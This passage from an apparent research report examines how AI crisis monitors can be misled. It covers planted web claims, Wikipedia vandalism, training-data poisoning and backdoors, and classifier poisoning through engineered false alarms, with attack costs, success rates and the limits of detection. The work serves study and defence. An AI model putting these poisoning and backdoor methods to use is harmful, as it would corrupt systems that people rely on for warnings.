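An agent *recovered* if it accepted a brand, then checked it and finally did not recommend it. With cautious instructions, agents that checked a brand after accepting it recovered in 17 of 23 cases (9 of 11 for the bare claim, 6 of 9 for the claim in context and 2 of 3 for the corroborated claim), although the paper's abstract says that cautious prompting "rarely converts verification into recovery". Such checks were rare, since agents visibly accepted a brand in about 330 runs. It might therefore work better to require a monitoring agent to make a check before every alert than to give it a general instruction to be careful.

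Cautious instructions added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question, increased the amount of text processed by about a quarter and made the answers slightly less useful. Switching on step-by-step reasoning also reduced the rate at which models were fooled, by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models tested.

### From shopping questions to a crisis

The rates in these studies may be too high for a well-covered crisis. An agent asked for a good restaurant can add an invented one to its list without contradicting anything else it has read, because many answers are acceptable. But the question of whether troops have entered a town has only one answer, and if reporters are there, a planted false claim would contradict their accounts. Half of the HAE-GEO questions asked agents to verify something, but the published rates combine these with requests for recommendations.

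Zhang and colleagues' attack also relies on finding a page that searches already return regularly, but a thread about an explosion does not exist until somebody reports it. An adversary could instead prepare to edit older pages that people will look up, such as the encyclopedia article on the town or a forum for the region. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents would rely on such pages in the first hours of a crisis.

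In Liu and colleagues' tests, the services cited a wider range of websites on news questions. For the typical service, the 20 most-cited sites supplied 31% of the citations on news questions and 42% to 47% on other kinds. But the news questions included subjects such as film awards, which hundreds of outlets cover. An invented attack on a remote village is more like the invented concept, because it creates its own data void.

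Delay also limits the attack. Most services took from one day to more than five days to cite the planted articles, and by then somebody would have checked many false alarms. But Doubao did so within an hour, so this delay is not a dependable defence. Corrections can also be slow to take effect. After Liu and colleagues deleted all the planted articles, Doubao continued to cite them for the remaining four days of the test.

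### Wikipedia in the first hours

Researchers have studied breaking-news coverage on Wikipedia more than on any other editable site, though few of the pages in the research-agent study came from there. Wikipedia articles usually appear soon after an event, but not immediately. *Covering breaking news on Wikipedia* (2012) quotes the researcher Brian Keegan, who found that the first edits come within two to three hours.

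Many people then work on the same page. In *Staying in the Loop*, Keegan, Gergle and Contractor studied 3,233 English articles about disasters and other breaking news, which averaged over 300 revisions each. A few people often make most of the edits. The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's own newspaper, discusses a breaking-news article on which ten contributors made 58% of the edits, while over half of all contributors made only one.

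A page with many editors can change from minute to minute. *MJ no more* (2013) describes how editors repeatedly switched Michael Jackson's article between the present and past tense in 2009, after a celebrity website reported his death but before it was officially confirmed. An AI system reading the page during that period could have concluded that Jackson was alive or dead, depending on the moment.

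Vandals targeted Wikipedia's article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine from its first day, 24 February 2022. For *Wikipedia in Wartime*, Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024) interviewed 13 experienced editors who had worked on articles about the war. Vandals changed "invasion" to "liberation" in the article's summary box, and one marked the conflict as "resolved". Within 12 hours, Wikipedia restricted editing to accounts more than 30 days old with over 500 edits. It had already barred most Russian state media as sources.

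These measures seem to have worked well on the main article. An earlier study that Kurek and colleagues cite found that editors undid each other's changes unusually often in the first week, but the rate returned to normal within two weeks. The editors they interviewed considered the main article fairly neutral and saw no clear evidence of a government operation. Experienced partisans were harder to stop, because they had the required 500 edits and knew how to use Wikipedia's rules in their arguments.

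Less prominent articles were in worse condition. One pro-Russian editor created pages about small battles and often cited sources that did not support the text, so others had to check every claim. Another wrote an unsourced three-sentence article saying that Ukraine's army had killed over 500 children. Wikipedia's editors approved its deletion in October 2022, but someone recreated it in November, and it was not finally removed until February 2023. A conflict monitor looking up a particular village is more likely to need one of these minor pages than the main article.

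Local editors may also be absent during a crisis, when a monitor most needs them. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) cites a study that found activity on both the Ukrainian and Russian editions fell significantly around the time of the invasion, then recovered.

Even a short-lived false edit can mislead a system that reads the page while the edit is up. In a hypothetical example, a monitor reads an article once an hour and editors remove each false statement after three minutes. The monitor then has a 5% chance of reading a single false edit made at a random time, and a 64% chance of reading at least one of 20 such edits. If nobody were watching the page, a single edit would stay up long enough for the monitor to read it.

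Wikipedia keeps a public record of every change, so a monitor could see who added a claim and how long it has survived. The monitor could treat any claim less than an hour old as unconfirmed, although this would also delay true news. It should also trace the claim to the source the article cites, because that source may be a news report the monitor has already counted.

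## Poisoned training data

A false sentence on a web page can affect an AI system long after editors delete it, if someone copied the page for training while the sentence was there. An adversary who poisons training data has to act months in advance, so they usually cannot plant the details of a particular attack or disaster. But planted text can change how a model interprets later reports, for instance by training it to treat one army's spokesmen as reliable or a certain militia as nonexistent.

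### From a public page to a training set

Developers take much of their training text from copies of the web, such as the public archive Common Crawl. They extract the text from each page, remove duplicates and apparent spam, and train the model on what is left, a stage called *pretraining*. Later training on smaller, more carefully chosen data teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes that pretraining text includes personal websites and blogs, so anyone can write something that might end up in a model's training data.

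Most planted text probably never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left under somebody else's web page would get into one. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of their test comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an adversary would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. The researchers worked on stored copies of pages, and live sites may block more comments.

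Planted text can change a model's behaviour generally, or only when a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. A triggered behaviour, which researchers call a *backdoor*, is harder to find because the model behaves normally in any test that does not include the trigger.

### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could get chosen material into a particular dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures again. Some of the addresses had expired, and anyone who bought them could have changed the pictures. In 2023, an outsider could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images for $60. The researchers bought a few addresses to count the downloads but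 supplied no pictures. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

Wikipedia was exposed in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site and its articles were copied on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if editors undid it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an adversary could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, although limits on editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the highest estimate was about 25%.

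Six of the image datasets then began publishing a hash of each picture, and a popular download program gained an option to check downloads against these hashes. The check stops this attack but also discards many harmless pictures. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the others had presumably just been resized or saved in another format.

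Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it. They estimated that editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. Delays would help least with little-read articles, such as those on villages and small battles.

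### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an adversary would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

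The planted documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without later training. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

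The result may not extend to much larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and how far training has progressed. Anthropic also points out that an adversary's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed.

The study also does not show that 250 documents can plant a false belief. The trigger phrase was rare, so the training data contained almost no other examples from which the models could learn a different response to it. A false claim about a famous battle has to compete with thousands of accurate accounts, but one about an obscure village may have very little competition, because a data void on the web is usually also a gap in the training data.

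### Planting false facts

Researchers have mostly studied false facts by further training finished models, which is much cheaper than training new ones from scratch. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a false fact typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that implausible facts required more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a small model on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. The two studies used different measures, but both suggest that false facts are harder to plant than gibberish.

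In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, by replacing 0.001% of it with AI-written medical misinformation, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre that led the study. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers to the researchers' test prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change.

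The researchers also built a program that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. A crisis monitor could check background facts in the same way, such as which province a town is in. It could not check whether troops entered the town this morning, because no database would contain that yet.

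Asking a model about a planted falsehood does not reveal how the falsehood affects its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. A simple program then picked the capital from eight cities using only a model's yes-or-no answers. It picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements, but its accuracy fell by 3 to 26 points because inconsistent answers also led it to unrelated cities. In further tests, training on the true facts corrected the models' direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

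Their second experiment used real misinformation about a disaster. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on these posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the unrelated text. The claim appeared in seven of the nine public briefings written by the model trained on the false posts.

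The model often repeated the arson story without the inflated figure of 183, so a fact-checker searching for that number would have missed those answers. They are a small example of narrative capture. But the false posts made up 1.76% of the further training data, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to control, and the effect varied a lot between runs.

### Does later training remove the poison?

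Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After pretraining with 0.1% planted text, the largest model favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to under 3 points, though the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

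In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They planted a harmful action in the pretraining data of AI agents, again at 0.1%, and then trained the agents on clean data in three stages. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of the test prompts, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 93%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

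A likely reason for the difference is that instruction training repeatedly teaches a model to answer ordinary questions evenly but never exposes it to the trigger. If so, later training should weaken a general bias in a crisis monitor more than a hidden rule about one town.

The backdoor was much weaker when Hu and colleagues planted fewer documents. With 2,500 planted documents and a rare phrase as the trigger, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, so 250 documents are evidently not enough for every behaviour. The document counts are not quite comparable, though, because the 2,500 documents were short and contained about as much text in total as the 250.

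### Monitors that learn from their own history

Some monitoring software could learn directly from the reports it receives, so an adversary may not need access to a language model's training data. Suppose a monitor uses a *classifier*, a program that sorts reports into real and false alarms, and its operators regularly retrain it on past alerts. The monitor has raised ten alerts for one district, and staff have confirmed eight. An adversary then provokes 90 false alarms there, and staff correctly mark them all as false. The confirmed share falls from 80% to 8%, and the retrained classifier may start to reject real reports from the district.

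The staff made no mistakes in this example, so more careful checking would not have prevented the problem. The error could also sustain itself, because a rejected report produces no alert, and the next round of training will not include the missed event unless someone adds it by hand.

Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a crisis monitor. The nearest evidence comes from rumour detectors. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which fabricated posts or sharing patterns corrupted the social media data that these detectors learn from.

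A reliability score learned from a source's record has a similar weakness. One standard formula estimates the chance that a source's next report is true as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

where n is the number of past reports and s the number that were true. A source with 98 true reports out of 98 gets a score of 99%. If its next report is a fabricated massacre, the score falls only to 98%, even after staff discover the lie. The formula assumes that the next report is like the earlier ones, but an adversary can report road closures accurately for a year and save the lie for when it matters. This too is an argument and not a tested attack, although ACLED's vetting of armed groups has the same weakness.

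Operators could limit the damage by scoring each source's reliability separately for routine and serious claims. Most sources have never reported a massacre, so honest witnesses and forgers alike would start with a low score for such claims.

### A manipulation that waits for a crisis

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), published in April by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), argues that poisoning could stay inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it. An adversary could then poison the data long before needing the effect, and defenders would not know whether their model was clean. For example, a monitor might work well for two years and then play down reports of troop movements near one border town.

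Researchers have demonstrated parts of this attack. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training and did not show up in ordinary tests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors. Some responded to a phrase giving the year, while others had no trigger phrase and wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. A biased monitor could treat an army or a ministry the same way. But nobody seems to have published a test that plants such behaviour in a crisis monitor, or shows that it could make one miss a crisis.

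The primer calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and cites four cases, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot did quickly change its behaviour in 2016. The case about Wikipedia and the LAION image datasets matches the work of Carlini and colleagues, who did not edit any articles or poison any datasets. A third case, on doses of the drug warfarin, was a research study. The fourth is the Pravda network, whose effect on training is still unknown.

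Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems both learn from Wikipedia and other public reference works, so the same false material could mislead both. An analyst's agreement with the model would then be weak evidence that the model was right. Agreement between two models would be little better if their developers had trained them on the same copies of the web.

### Testing a model for poison

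Standard tests are nearly useless for detecting poisoned models. They failed to reveal the poisoned medical models and Hu and colleagues' agents, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports normal scores for models further trained on poisoned medical data. Tests on examples held out of training have to cover the subject an adversary would want to change.

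A monitor's operators could take reports of past crises, change the place, date and armed group, and see whether the alerts change. They should test the alerts, not just the model's factual answers, since Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can answer factual questions correctly and still make wrong decisions. Operators can find a bias about a known town or army this way, but they would probably miss a trigger that nobody thought to include.

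Specialised scanners look for triggers directly, with mixed results. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a scanner that ranked the true trigger first for a publicly released backdoored model. It failed to extract the trigger from two other models, although their backdoors worked every time.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender full access to each model but not to its training data. Three automatic search methods never recovered the planted trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers found the real one wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put it on the list. A defender can test every single word in a model's vocabulary but not every possible phrase.

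A model poisoned with a general bias has no trigger for a scanner to find. The scanner in *Localize-and-Detect* flagged none of 18 models poisoned this way. However, the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading it might have noticed something wrong.

### Keeping the data clean

Filtering before training has to be extremely thorough if a small, fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model. An adversary would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them, which would be very difficult by hand but much easier with software. Existing quality filters are also not designed to recognise deception. In Graf and colleagues' test, they passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant.

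Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Rewriting that keeps a page's meaning will also keep its false statements. When Graf and colleagues tested this method, it removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about the world.

Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance instead, by removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing dated snapshots of a page to find recently added text. They did not test either idea. Removing comments would probably do little harm to a general chatbot, but a model meant to recognise eyewitness reports could lose some of its best training examples.

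For a monitor's own classifier, provenance records are easy to keep and probably more useful. If operators store each training example with its source, date and the name of whoever confirmed it, they can later remove everything from a source they no longer trust. They can also keep dated copies of the classifier and run the old and new versions on the same reports. This comparison would reveal a sudden drop in alerts from one district, but staff would still have to find out whether the district had become more peaceful.

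Continuing to train a poisoned model on clean text has had mixed results. It slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors and removed most of the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived it. Training a new model on clean data is safer, because it is never trained on the planted text. This might take an afternoon for a small classifier, but few monitors could afford to do it for a language model, so most depend on the developer's precautions.

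Retraining the classifier from scratch also requires data that the operators know to be clean. If they can tell when the suspected attack began, they could use only material from before that date. But the older the data, the less the new classifier will learn about armed groups that have formed since, or about the people who now report from the area.
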